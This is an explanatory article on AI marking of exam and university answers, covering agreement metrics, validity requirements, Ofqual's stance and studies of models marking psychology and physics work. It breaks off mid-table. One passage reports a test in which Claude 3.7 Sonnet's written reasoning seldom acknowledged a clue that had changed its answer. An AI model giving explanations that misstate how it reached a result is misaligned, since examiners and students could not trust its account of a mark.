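# Automatic grading of exam and quiz answers by AI: reliability requirements and failure modes

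## How automatic grading works and how its accuracy is measured

Automatic grading is the use of software to mark students' answers, with or without a person checking the marks. It is old and uncontroversial for multiple-choice tests, because a machine only has to read the ticked box and compare it with the examiner's key. Constructed responses, which students write or draw themselves, range from a one-word label to a full essay. They are harder to grade because two students can earn full marks with sentences that have hardly a word in common.

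Research on automatic grading has focused on two tasks, short-answer scoring and essay scoring. Short-answer scoring gives marks for correct content in replies of up to two or three sentences. Essay scoring mostly rates the quality of the writing in pieces of about 300 words and gives much less weight to whether the content is correct. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's qualifications regulator Ofqual, notes that machine essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and in the TOEFL test of English. The usual motive is to save time and money, though some exam bodies also hope for more consistent marking. How accurate the software needs to be depends on its use. A wrong mark does little harm on a practice quiz but can lose a student a place when the exam is high-stakes, meaning that its result affects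 admission, graduation, a qualification or a school's official rating.

### From the page to the recorded mark

Suppose a science exam asks, for two marks, why a candle goes out under a glass jar. A student writes a sentence by hand and the exam centre scans the page. Had the student typed it, the software could start work at once, but as Williamson points out, most answers in England's high-stakes exams are still handwritten. Something has to turn the ink into text first. That can be a separate handwriting recogniser. It can also be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and can work from the scan directly. (A plain language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to written instructions.)

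The marker then compares the answer with the rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks, which British exam boards call a mark scheme. For the candle question, the rubric might give one mark for saying that burning needs oxygen and one for saying that the flame uses up the oxygen in the jar. Rubrics for essays more often describe levels of quality, and the marker chooses the level that fits best. Choosing a level takes a good deal of judgement, whereas matching an answer to a listed point takes little, because the examiners did most of the judging when they wrote the list.

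In the simplest software, a programmer turns the rubric into fixed rules, such as giving the mark if the word "oxygen" appears, accepting certain misspellings, and accepting or refusing the chemical symbol. With a language model, the rubric usually goes into the prompt, which is the instructions and material that the model receives with each answer it grades. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three commercial models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, and tested 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments. The versions contained the university's full rubric, a condensed one or none. Some included how often each grade normally occurs. In some versions the model had to give a mark straight away, while in others it first had to judge each criterion, or choose a degree class and then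 a mark within it.

The model replies in text, and another program has to find the mark in it. Corsi and colleagues therefore required each reply to contain a mark from the university's permitted scale, a statement of confidence (which proved uninformative) and a probability for each permitted mark. A reply that breaks the required format, for example by giving no mark or a mark of 3 out of 2, is a format violation and provides no usable mark. Otherwise, the program stores the mark. The exam body may use that mark as the result, average it with a human marker's, or use it only to flag human marks that look odd.

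To measure the machine's accuracy, someone compares its mark with a reference mark, which is a human mark or an average of human marks. English exam boards check human examiners in a similar way. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for certain answers in advance. The boards then include these answers unannounced in an examiner's allocation, typically at a rate of about 5%, and compare the examiner's mark with the definitive one. The definitive mark is simply correct for an answer like "oxygen", but for an essay it is the opinion of the most senior examiner, and Williamson recommends speaking of agreement with it rather than accuracy.

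### Four kinds of system

Beyond fixed rules there are four main kinds of grading system, and they arrived roughly in the order below.

The oldest counts things. Ellis Page had taught high school English in the early 1950s and remembered weekends lost to a box of essays. At the University of Connecticut in December 1964 he began Project Essay Grade, and the method he set out in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) is still recognisable. Teachers first judged 272 school essays, at least four teachers to each. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A program then counted 30 features of every essay, among them commas, spelling errors, prepositions and the average length of words. Finally a standard regression found the weights that brought the sum

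$$\text{predicted mark} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{30}x_{30}$$

as close as possible to the teachers' judgements, where each $x$ is one of the counts.

Page treated countable features of an essay, such as commas, as approximations of the qualities a teacher cares about. He called the features "proxes" and the qualities "trins", for intrinsic. For example, the share of uncommon words is a prox for aptness of word choice. The best single prox was variation in word length, which correlated at 0.53 with the teachers' judgements. All 30 proxes together reached 0.71. In a stricter test, he set the weights on half the essays and graded the other half. He compared five judges, four people and the computer, and left readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations between pairs of judges all fell between 0.44 and 0.61. He also conceded that the program largely ignored word order,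 so a thoroughly scrambled essay would have kept most of its grade.

Computing was too expensive for this to spread, and the work stopped for about two decades. Education Week (1995) reported that Page, then at Duke University, had been testing a revived version for three years. Commercial rivals appeared later in the 1990s. Current feature engines use far more features, up to about 1,500, and many of them are closer to what examiners value. The main strength of the design is that an expert can still trace how each feature contributed to a mark. Developers still face Page's problem that counting an essay's length may bring the marks closer to human ones even when length is irrelevant to the skill being tested.

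In 2016 researchers began to replace the list of features with neural networks. A neural network takes in the words as strings of numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and outputs a mark. During training, a program compares that mark with the human one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this over many essays. Nobody has to specify which patterns are useful. According to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), marks from the early networks agreed with human marks better than those from feature engines did, especially on longer and more complex essays. However, even the designers can't readily say why an essay got its mark.

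Such a network starts with no knowledge of language and learns only from the marked essays. Fine-tuning instead starts with a model already trained on a lot of general text, commonly Google's BERT, and trains it further on answers that people have marked. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes fine-tuned BERT as a standard baseline in the field. These systems tend to do best on the question whose marked answers they were trained on.

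This is a problem for exam boards in England, which set new papers for each sitting and almost never try out the questions beforehand, so they have no marked answers on exam day. The fourth kind of system, a general language model that is only prompted, is appealing because it needs no training on the task. It gets the rubric and perhaps a few marked examples, and one system could in principle mark every subject. However, Uto reports that fine-tuned models still tend to be more accurate where enough marked answers are available. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on short answers by schoolchildren and found that the best prompted results from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 fell far below a baseline from 2012. Both models are old by now, so the gap may well have narrowed.

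The table below follows a comparison by Williamson.

| Kind of system | What people supply | Can an expert trace the mark? | Same answer, same mark every time? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature engine | Chosen features and marked answers | Yes | Yes | Human marking |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | Marked answers | No | Yes | Human marking |
| Fine-tuned language model | Marked answers, added to general training text | No | Not necessarily | Human marking and the general text |
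| Prompted language model | Rubric and instructions | No | Not necessarily | The general text |

A common hybrid method for short answers looks for a close match between a new answer and one that a person has already marked, and gives the new answer the same mark.

### Measuring agreement with human marks

Ten answers to a two-mark question are enough to show how the usual measures work and where each is blind.

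| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the machine mark and the reference mark, ignoring direction. Here, two of the ten answers are off by one mark each, so the MAE is 2/10, or 0.2. The MAE is easy to understand, but it means little without the maximum mark, since 0.2 is 10% of the 2 marks available here but only 0.2% of a 100-mark scale.

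The signed error is the average of the machine mark minus the reference mark. A positive value means the machine gives higher marks than the reference on average, and a negative value means it gives lower ones. Here the errors are +1 and −1, so the signed error is 0.

The standardised mean difference is the machine's average mark minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks, so it can be compared across exams with different scales. It is also 0 here. If the machine had raised answer 3 and left answer 8 alone, the averages would differ by 0.1, which is about 0.13 of the human standard deviation of 0.77. A 2012 framework that Williamson reproduces lists this among the checks to repeat for separate groups of students, since a machine that is fair on average can still mark one group too harshly.

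Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures only how closely the machine and the human agree on the order of the answers. It ranges from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For the ten answers, it is 0.82. A machine that gave every answer one mark more than the human did would still get a 1, so rank correlation cannot detect general leniency.

Most published studies lead with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) gives the standard formula, which simplifies to

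$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared gap between the human mark and the machine mark for the same answer, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared gap expected if the human and the machine each gave out their actual totals of each mark at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

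In the example, the two errors each have a squared gap of 1, so the average over the ten answers is 0.2. The average expected by chance comes from pairing every human mark with every machine mark, which gives 100 pairs. Twelve pairs are two marks apart and contribute 4 each, and 52 are one mark apart and contribute 1 each. The sum is 100, so the average is 1.0. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 0.80.

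A QWK of 0.80 is the boundary between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement under the conventional labels given in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026). Yet the machine gave a mark to one of the three students who deserved none, and took a mark from one of the three who deserved full marks. It marked every answer in the middle correctly. This pattern is called compression, the tendency to mark weak work too high and strong work too low, and Corsi and colleagues found it in all three of their models. The signed error doesn't show it because the two mistakes cancel. QWK changes very little. The machine's marks have a standard deviation of 0.63 against 0.77 for the human ones, nearly a fifth less, but this puts QWK less than 0.02 below the correlation of 0.82. Detecting compression requires comparing the spreads or calculating the signed error separately for weak and strong answers.

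QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose the machine had marked all the weak and strong answers correctly but got two middling ones wrong, giving one 0 and the other 2. The MAE would still be 0.2 and the signed error still 0, but QWK would rise to 0.86, because more widely spread marks produce more disagreement by chance. Comparing QWK values from two exams with different scales or different students is risky for the same reason. The chance correction does help identify a machine that gives every answer 1 mark. Such a machine would have a signed error of 0 and a tolerable-looking MAE of 0.6, but its QWK would be exactly 0.

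### How far human markers agree

All of these measures treat the reference mark as correct, but people who mark the same work often disagree. In a 1912 experiment, Starch and Elliot gave copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, and the marks ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of marking research describes this experiment and a study by the National Union of Students, in which five markers read the same 50 essays and the average difference per essay was 19 marks out of 100.

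Subject and question type account for much of the variation in agreement between markers. Murphy compared original marks with re-marks for English exams of the 1970s and found a correlation of 0.73 for one A-level paper from 1976, but at least 0.98 for every mathematics paper from 1977. Ofqual's 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* also found a large gap between subjects. A candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The 0.52 overstates the problem, because some answers have more than one defensible mark and the method counts only one of them as right.

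Corsi and colleagues take their benchmark for university work from Dracup's 1997 analysis of UK psychology degrees. In compulsory units, the correlation between the first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In some of the smaller optional units, there was no statistically significant correlation. Meadows and Billington point out that each correlation is for a whole unit, with its separate pieces of assessment combined. Combining lets random errors cancel, so agreement on a single essay was probably lower. They also report that when Dracup averaged the marks over all units, the two markers' averages correlated at 0.93, close enough to put most students within two per cent of their true score. Laming studied blind pairs of markers in another university exam and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 in one year, the only year of his that Corsi and colleagues quote, but 0.13 to 0.37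 in the next, which he considered too low to support the degree classes awarded.

Dracup's averaging result applies to human marking errors, which go in different directions and so average out over a whole degree. It doesn't apply to a machine that compresses marks toward the middle, because the machine does this on every paper and a strong student loses a little each time.

The human disagreement level, meaning how far two human markers of the same answers differ from each other, is the natural yardstick. A machine that correlates at 0.75 with the reference mark is doing respectably on essays and badly on algebra. But human disagreement also limits what any machine can score, and Uto has worked out how much. The derivation treats each human mark as a true score $T$ plus a random error $e$. The reliability of one marker is then the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences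 between answers:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(e)}$$

Averaging two markers' scores halves the error term, which raises reliability from $\rho_1$ for one marker to $\rho_2$ for the average. A machine that always gave the true score would reach a QWK of only about $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ against that average, because the average still contains error. A machine as error-prone as one human marker would reach about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$.

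Uto applied this to essays from a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, which remain a standard test set. On the first of its eight essay questions, the two human markers had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, and fine-tuned BERT had a QWK of 0.80 with the average of their marks. Most of BERT's lead is an artefact, because an average of two markers contains less error than the single marker each human was compared with. Against the same average, a machine as good as one human would score 0.78 and a perfect one 0.92, so BERT was about level with one human. Over all eight questions BERT averaged 0.75, the same as the two markers with each other but below the 0.81 expected of a machine equal to one human. On three of the eight, it scored lower than the markers did with each other.

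The calculation assumes that markers' errors are independent, and Uto warns that the ceilings come out too high if markers share a bias. Two teachers who both favour long words will agree about essays full of them, and averaging their marks does not remove the bias. A machine trained on those marks can learn the same bias and agree more closely with the teachers as a result. This is one reason agreement alone cannot establish validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a mark as a measure of the knowledge or skill that examiners mean to test.

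## What must be shown before a machine's marks can stand

A university that admits a student because of a science result assumes that the questions drew out what the student knows, that the marks reflect the quality of the answers, that the total would have been similar on other questions from the same syllabus, and that students with good results tend to cope with the degree. In a validity argument, the exam body states each assumption and weighs the evidence for and against it. If any one assumption is poorly supported, it undermines the admission decision, even when the others are well supported.

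The table condenses a framework by Shaw and Crisp that Williamson uses as a reference point in the Ofqual paper. The last column adds what can go wrong when a machine does the marking.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence needed | Risk from a machine marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | The question draws out the intended knowledge or skill | Expert review of questions and real answers | Students write for the machine |
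| Answer to mark | The mark reflects the quality of the answer | Agreement with sound human marks, and tests of what earns marks | The machine rewards something irrelevant that good answers happen to share |
| Marks to reported result | The total would be similar on other questions from the syllabus | Comparisons across questions and papers | The same error recurs on every question of one type |
| Result to decision | The result indicates how the student will do next | Later success in study or work, and the number of wrong grades | Small errors push students across a grade boundary |

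The machine only produces the mark, yet it can affect every link. Students who know that software will mark their essays may put their effort into whatever they think it rewards. An exam body that tests the machine on old answers, written for human readers, will miss this. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, thought that researchers had been wrong to neglect the problem. (David Williamson, the lead author, is not the Joanna Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper.)

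The harm a machine's marking errors can do depends on how much of the total score it determines. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes an English test for schoolchildren with 43 marks in its reading and writing sections. A machine that marks one of the two-mark questions determines less than 5% of that total. If it marked all six written questions, it would determine 17 of the 43 marks, or about 40%. Schools use the test to decide which children need extra help with English, so an error repeated across all six questions could prevent a child from getting that help.

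### The 2012 thresholds

Williamson and colleagues at ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, set the best-known numerical standards for the second link, from answer to mark. The table applies them to the ten answers from the previous section.

| Check | Threshold | Ten-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between machine and human | At least 0.70 | 0.80, a pass |
| Degradation: QWK between two humans minus QWK between machine and human | Less than 0.10 | Depends on the second human |
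| Standardised mean difference, all students | Less than 0.15 in either direction | 0, a pass |
| Standardised mean difference, each group | Less than 0.10 in either direction | Depends on who wrote answers 3 and 8 |

The figure of 0.70 is a rule of thumb. As Casabianca and colleagues explain, it means the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in the marks, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. The other half is error, but the figure does not measure how many students would get the wrong grade. The thresholds were also meant for a machine that checks a human marker or contributes a mark alongside one, and the 2012 authors advised that a machine marking alone might need stricter ones.

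Degradation can't be calculated from the ten answers because only one person marked them. If a second marker agreed with the first on everything except answer 7, giving it 2 instead of 1, the two people would have a QWK of 0.92. The machine's 0.80 is 0.12 lower, so it would fail. If the second marker also gave answer 4 a 0 instead of a 1, human agreement would drop to 0.86 and the machine would pass with the same marks. A relative threshold is easier to meet where the human marking is poor, which is why the framework pairs it with an absolute one.

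The check by group is unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose five of the ten students speak English at home and five don't, and that answer 3 came from the first group and answer 8 from the second. Relative to the overall human standard deviation, the machine's marks are 0.26 too high for the first group and 0.26 too low for the second. Both groups fail the check, although the overall difference is still 0. Yet each gap comes from a one-mark error on a single answer. If errors are as common as in this example, they have a standard deviation of about 0.58 on the same scale, and the 95% margin of error for a group of $n$ students is $1.96 \times 0.58/\sqrt{n}$. An exam body would need about 130 answers from each group to reduce that margin to 0.10, the limit itself, and more than 500 to reduce it to 0.05.

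None of the four checks looks for compression, and the machine in the example clears the QWK threshold comfortably in spite of it.

Casabianca and colleagues studied a measure that deals with a different weakness, the error in the human marks. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares the machine's mark $M$ with the true score $T$, the average of a very large number of human marks:

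$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M,T)}{\text{var}(T)}, \qquad \text{MSE}(M,T) = \text{MSE}(M,H) - \sigma^2$$

MSE is the average squared gap between machine and human marks, $H$ is a human mark, and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of human marks, which can be estimated from double marking. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving every answer the average mark. If the human marks in the example contained no error, the PRMSE would be 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 0.67. If two humans correlated at 0.85 with each other, the PRMSE would rise to 0.78, because some of the gap between machine and human would be due to human error.

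The same researchers found a question on which the machine had a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of only 0.01, but a PRMSE of 0.25. When human and machine marks are equally spread out, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72, so these figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same marks. The discrepancy may arise because PRMSE needs answers with two human marks, which are often a small subset (568 of 11,532 test takers in their main data), or because rounding the machine's marks can change one measure much more than the other. Whatever the cause, an exam body that checked only the usual thresholds would have had no reason to investigate.

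ETS has moved away from universal cut-offs. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) recommends that each testing programme set and justify its own cut-offs, according to how it will use the marks and what harm errors could do.

### Why Ofqual's paper asks for more than agreement

Williamson argues that passing all of these checks would still not justify using a machine's marks in a high-stakes exam, and first asks what the exam body is claiming. It may claim only that the machine predicts the mark a human would have given, or that it complements human markers by being better at some parts of the job and worse at others. A stronger claim is that the machine does exactly what human markers do, flaws included, and the most ambitious is that it marks better than they do. Agreement with human marks on its own supports only the first claim,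 because any method that produces similar marks satisfies it, including counting commas, as Page did.

Predicting examiners' marks may be enough for flagging ones that look odd, but it is a poor basis for replacing the examiners. Training can give a lot of weight to a minor feature that the software measures well and little to an important one that it measures badly, even when the machine's marks agree closely with the examiners'. Two examiners disagree largely because each has quirks, but a machine can also differ systematically from an examiner, for example by penalizing spelling errors more heavily, which hurts the same kind of student every time.

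Such differences are hard to find by inspecting a language model. Williamson points out that an exam body couldn't tell, without further tests, whether a model had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. Agreement might barely fall, since students who start well often finish well, but a student who made the decisive point in the last paragraph would lose marks.

A model's explanation of its marks is not reliable evidence of how it reached them. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) cites a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions with and without a clue. On one set of questions where the clue had changed the answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the clue only 30% of the time on average. Methods that change words in the student's answer and record how the mark changes are more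 trustworthy, but they show the effect of single words better than how the model weighed a whole argument.

Ferrara and Qunbar would accept some opacity. They proposed in 2022 that a machine's marks should count as valid if a significant portion of its features are explainable and relevant and the marks are at least as accurate as human ones. Williamson sees the appeal of a standard that developers could meet, but notes that nobody has settled what "significant portion" or "explainable" should mean. The proposal also suits a feature engine much better than a prompted language model, which has no list of chosen features to assess.

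Williamson's next requirement is evidence from the qualification in question. The reasoning comes from Bennett and Zhang, who argued in 2015 that a validity argument must be made for a particular testing programme, with its own purpose, tasks and students, and not for a scoring engine in general. Corsi and colleagues have since found that agreement in university marking depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. Schneider and colleagues go further and recommend checking the machine on every exam, because questions vary so much. They admit that the human marking this requires takes away much of the benefit. The extra marking is a particular burden in England, where the papers are always new. An English-language test that sets the same kinds of task to similar candidates for years can spread the work of gathering evidence over many sittings.

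The evidence required should also increase with the stakes and with the machine's share of the decision. A machine that only sends doubtful human marks for review needs less evidence than one whose mark is averaged with a human's, and a machine that marks alone needs the most. Williamson recommends a 2024 ETS study of GPT-4 on a high-stakes writing test as a worked example. The researchers judged the evidence too weak for reporting GPT-4's marks unless they were combined with marks from a feature engine or from people. They wanted better evidence that the model would give the same marks again, and a larger sample for comparing its marks with human marks. A newer model would need both kinds of evidence.

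Williamson accepts that there are good arguments for machine marking in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, though Ofqual's current rules forbid it as the only source of a mark. In Williamson's view, the evidence so far doesn't support it in general, but exam bodies could still produce enough evidence for particular qualifications. Williamson leaves open how much they would need, and reports that there is no consensus on what would be sufficient when a machine marks everything and people check a sample.

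### Is this a double standard?

One objection is that human marking wouldn't meet these requirements either. Examiners disagree, sometimes badly, and nobody can directly inspect their reasoning. Zerilli and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 2019. They argued that neural networks are opaque but not much more opaque than people, so critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. Machines may even have an advantage. NCIEA's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes a human marker who overlooks missing required points after being impressed by something the rubric doesn't ask for, or by an opinion the marker shares. Software that ignored such extras would be fairer.

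Maclure replied in 2021 that Zerilli and colleagues compare the wrong things. A single judge may be biased, but courts have procedures designed to neutralise the weaknesses of individual judges, so the AI should be compared with the whole institution. Exam marking has similar procedures, including training, shared mark schemes and checks on each marker. Adams adds that human decisions are easier to make sense of, even without an explanation, because people understand the social norms behind them.

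Morley and Walland apply this reasoning to exams. An examiner can annotate a script to show where it met the criteria and can explain a surprising mark to a team leader. They argue that the explanation deserves trust because the examiner works among colleagues, answers to a chain of supervisors and usually cares about getting students' results right. They also cite studies of bias, including one in which Baird varied the names and handwriting on A-level chemistry and English literature scripts to suggest a male or a female candidate, and found no bias in the marks.

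The weakest part of this case is its trust in examiners' explanations. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can't give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions, as Williamson acknowledges. An honest examiner may still be mistaken about why an essay got 14 rather than 16. Most of the bias studies are more than twenty years old and mainly concern gender. Morley and Walland also say explicitly that they are comparing machines with well-functioning human marking. An exam board with trained and monitored examiners may meet that standard, but a tired lecturer marking eighty essays alone probably doesn't.

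The legal protection of human marks doesn't always depend on how well they are explained. In England and Wales, the body that reviews student complaints can't overrule a university on matters of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students can challenge whether anyone formed a view, but not the view itself. Bauckham (2026), writing in *Ofqual boss* as Ofqual's chief regulator, also emphasises who is responsible for a mark and whether a student can contest it. Even a technically perfect system would fail his test if people didn't understand how it worked or who would answer for its mistakes. A right to have an examiner re-mark the answer would partly meet this objection.

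People aren't fully transparent, so demanding full transparency from machines is a double standard. Scale is a better reason to require more evidence for machines than for human examiners. A harsh examiner affects one batch of scripts, which supervisors can compare with others. If one model marks the whole country and misjudges a certain way of writing, it affects every student who writes that way, and there is no other batch to compare. This justifies more checking before use, but it doesn't mean that the machine must mark more accurately than the people it replaces. Schneider and colleagues set human-level accuracy as the general target for short answers, which seems reasonable provided the machine reaches it for each group of students as well as on average.

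### A validation protocol

To meet these demands, an exam body could follow seven steps, which draw on the ETS guide and the industry guidelines that Williamson reprints.

1. Decide on the use and the limits before seeing any results. The exam body should write down which questions the machine will mark, for which students, and whether its mark will stand alone, count alongside a human mark or only trigger a review. The 2012 thresholds can serve as a minimum for a machine that works beside a person. If the exam has grade boundaries, there should also be a limit on the share of students whose grade would change.

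2. Freeze the system. That means the exact model version, the prompt and the settings, and also the handwriting recogniser and the program that extracts the mark from the reply. Providers sometimes update commercial models without warning, so the contract should guarantee a fixed version for the whole exam period.

3. Have people double-mark a fresh sample. The answers must come from the students and questions that the machine will face, and nobody may have used them to train the model or adjust the prompt. With a new paper, this is possible only after the sitting. Two examiners mark each answer without seeing the machine's mark or each other's, and a senior examiner settles large differences. The exam body should keep the two original marks, because it needs them to estimate human error. In an exam with 100,000 candidates, double-marking 500 answers to each question takes 1,000 human marks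 per question, or 1% of the work of marking everything by hand. A university course with 60 students can't produce a sample of that size at all, and Corsi and colleagues' findings make it risky to borrow evidence from elsewhere.

4. Run the machine several times on the same answers. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports a trial of five models, now outdated, on 67 Italian psychology essays. Repeated runs of the same model agreed so poorly that the median Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run ranks the essays identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was below 0.30. The exam body should record how often a mark changes between runs and how often a student's grade would change with it. A rule set in advance should say which run counts. Format violations belong in the results as failures, since leaving them out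 makes the machine look better than it is.

5. Break the results down by question, by mark range and by group of students. For each, the report should give the signed error, the largest gaps, and the agreement between machine and human next to the agreement between the two humans. The breakdown by mark range is what exposes compression. With 20 questions and six groups there are 120 comparisons, and about six will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to double-mark more answers from that group before drawing a conclusion. It isn't a reason to ignore the gap.

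6. Test what earns the marks. Examiners can take real answers and remove the sentence that deserves the credit, or move it to the end, or add padding that deserves nothing. The mark should fall in the first case and stay the same in the other two, unless the rubric also rewards structure or concision. Agreement figures can't supply this evidence, and it would catch a model that reads only the first half.

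7. Keep checking after launch, and revalidate after any change. US state testing programmes typically double-score 10–20% of written answers, according to Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, and a machine's marks deserve a similar routine. The choice of answers to re-mark needs care. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the way in which a programme selects answers for re-marking can by itself make markers appear to have become harsher or more lenient. One remedy is to analyse the answers at each original mark separately and then combine the results. A new model version, prompt, rubric or type of question, or a different population of students, should send the exam body back to step 2. Running a stored set of answers before every sitting will catch silent changes to the model, but only fresh answers can show whether students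 have started to write differently for the machine.

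## Studies that compare machine and human marks on written answers

Much of the evidence on machine marking comes from studies in which researchers have a machine re-mark work that people have already marked, then compare the two sets of marks. Such studies are cheap, can use real student work, and don't affect anyone's result. Their main weakness is the human mark used as the reference, which may come from only one person.

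### Long university assignments

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan University (456) and Nottingham (172). All had counted towards a degree, and they included exam essays, coursework essays, research reports and case studies. The average length at each university was between 1,300 and 1,700 words. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100, without seeing any examples of marked work. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and kept the other 608 for the test.

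| University | Assignments in the test | Best QWK, models averaged | Best QWK, single model | Average error, models averaged | Same degree class, models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.609 (GPT-5.4) | 5.2 marks | 61% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.409 (Claude) | 5.2 marks | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 0.334 (Claude) | 8.3 marks | 35% |

Every QWK in the table is below the 0.70 that the 2012 framework asks for. The Manchester result is weaker than it looks even at 35%. About 36% of the assignments there had human marks in the 60s, the upper-second class, so a rule that put everything in that class would have done as well. (Such a rule would have a QWK of 0, so the models did pick up some real differences.)

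GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester and Nottingham, so the Cambridge results would have led either of those universities to a poor choice of model.

The mix of grades explains very little of these differences, even though the models did best on work in the 60s and Cambridge had a lot of it. The average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues calculate that only 0.4 marks of this came from the grade mix. Among assignments that human markers had placed in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge. The type of assignment doesn't explain the gap either, because the error hardly varied by type within each university. The models may have performed worse on Manchester's tasks, or the human marks there may have been less consistent, but it is impossible to tell which because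 each assignment has only a single moderated mark.

Accuracy varied unpredictably across the 27 prompts. Gemini's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Telling the models how often each grade occurs reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. Adding the university's full rubric helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks, even though human markers work from that rubric. The best prompt at one university was usually not the best at another, but some of that is probably chance, because the best prompt was chosen using as few as 27 assignments.

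### Compression

All three models compressed marks towards a point near 61. The averaged machine mark was 11.6 marks above the human mark for work that people had given less than 50, and 2.9 above it for work in the 50s. It was 1.7 below the human mark for work between 60 and 64, 3.9 below for work between 65 and 69, and 11.9 below for First-class work, which starts at 70. Two assignments that were ten marks apart in the human marking were only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average in the machine marking.

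Some of this compression would appear even with a perfect machine, because human marks contain error and the assignments with the highest human marks tend to include those that the marker overrated. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in human marks reflects real differences in quality, a machine that always gave the true mark would turn a ten-mark human gap into a gap of $10\rho$ marks on average. If $\rho$ is 0.7 and the average mark is 63, an essay that a person marked at 75 would deserve about 71 on average. Dracup's correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers suggest that a perfect machine would produce gaps of 4.7 to 9.3 marks. The models' gaps were only 2.5 to 3 marks, so the compression is real, but the errors of almost 12 marks at the two ends overstate it.

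The bunching of marks in the middle of the scale is also hard to remove. The researchers tried warning the models about it in the prompt and telling them to use the whole scale, but this improved none of them. They then tried correcting the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 marks to everything Claude gave, to offset its general harshness, reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks and raised its QWK across all three universities from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks as well, until they were as widely spread as the human ones, raised the QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6, because stretching moves every mark further from the middle, including those that were already wrong. An exam body that judged the correction by QWK alone would adopt it and give students less accurate marks.

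### How the task affects accuracy

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026; *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*) had up to five models mark four very different sets of physics work at Durham University. (This is Tom Hardy, not the Michael Hardy who wrote *Autoscoring Anticlimax*.) The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Only the first three could take images, which the plots required. The table gives the range across single models marking without a solution, marking guidance or marked examples, except that they had a short description of the scale for the plots.

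| Task | Amount of work | Rank correlation with human marks | Average error, as a share of the marks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, A-level and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | 0.72 to 0.85 | 9% to 19% |
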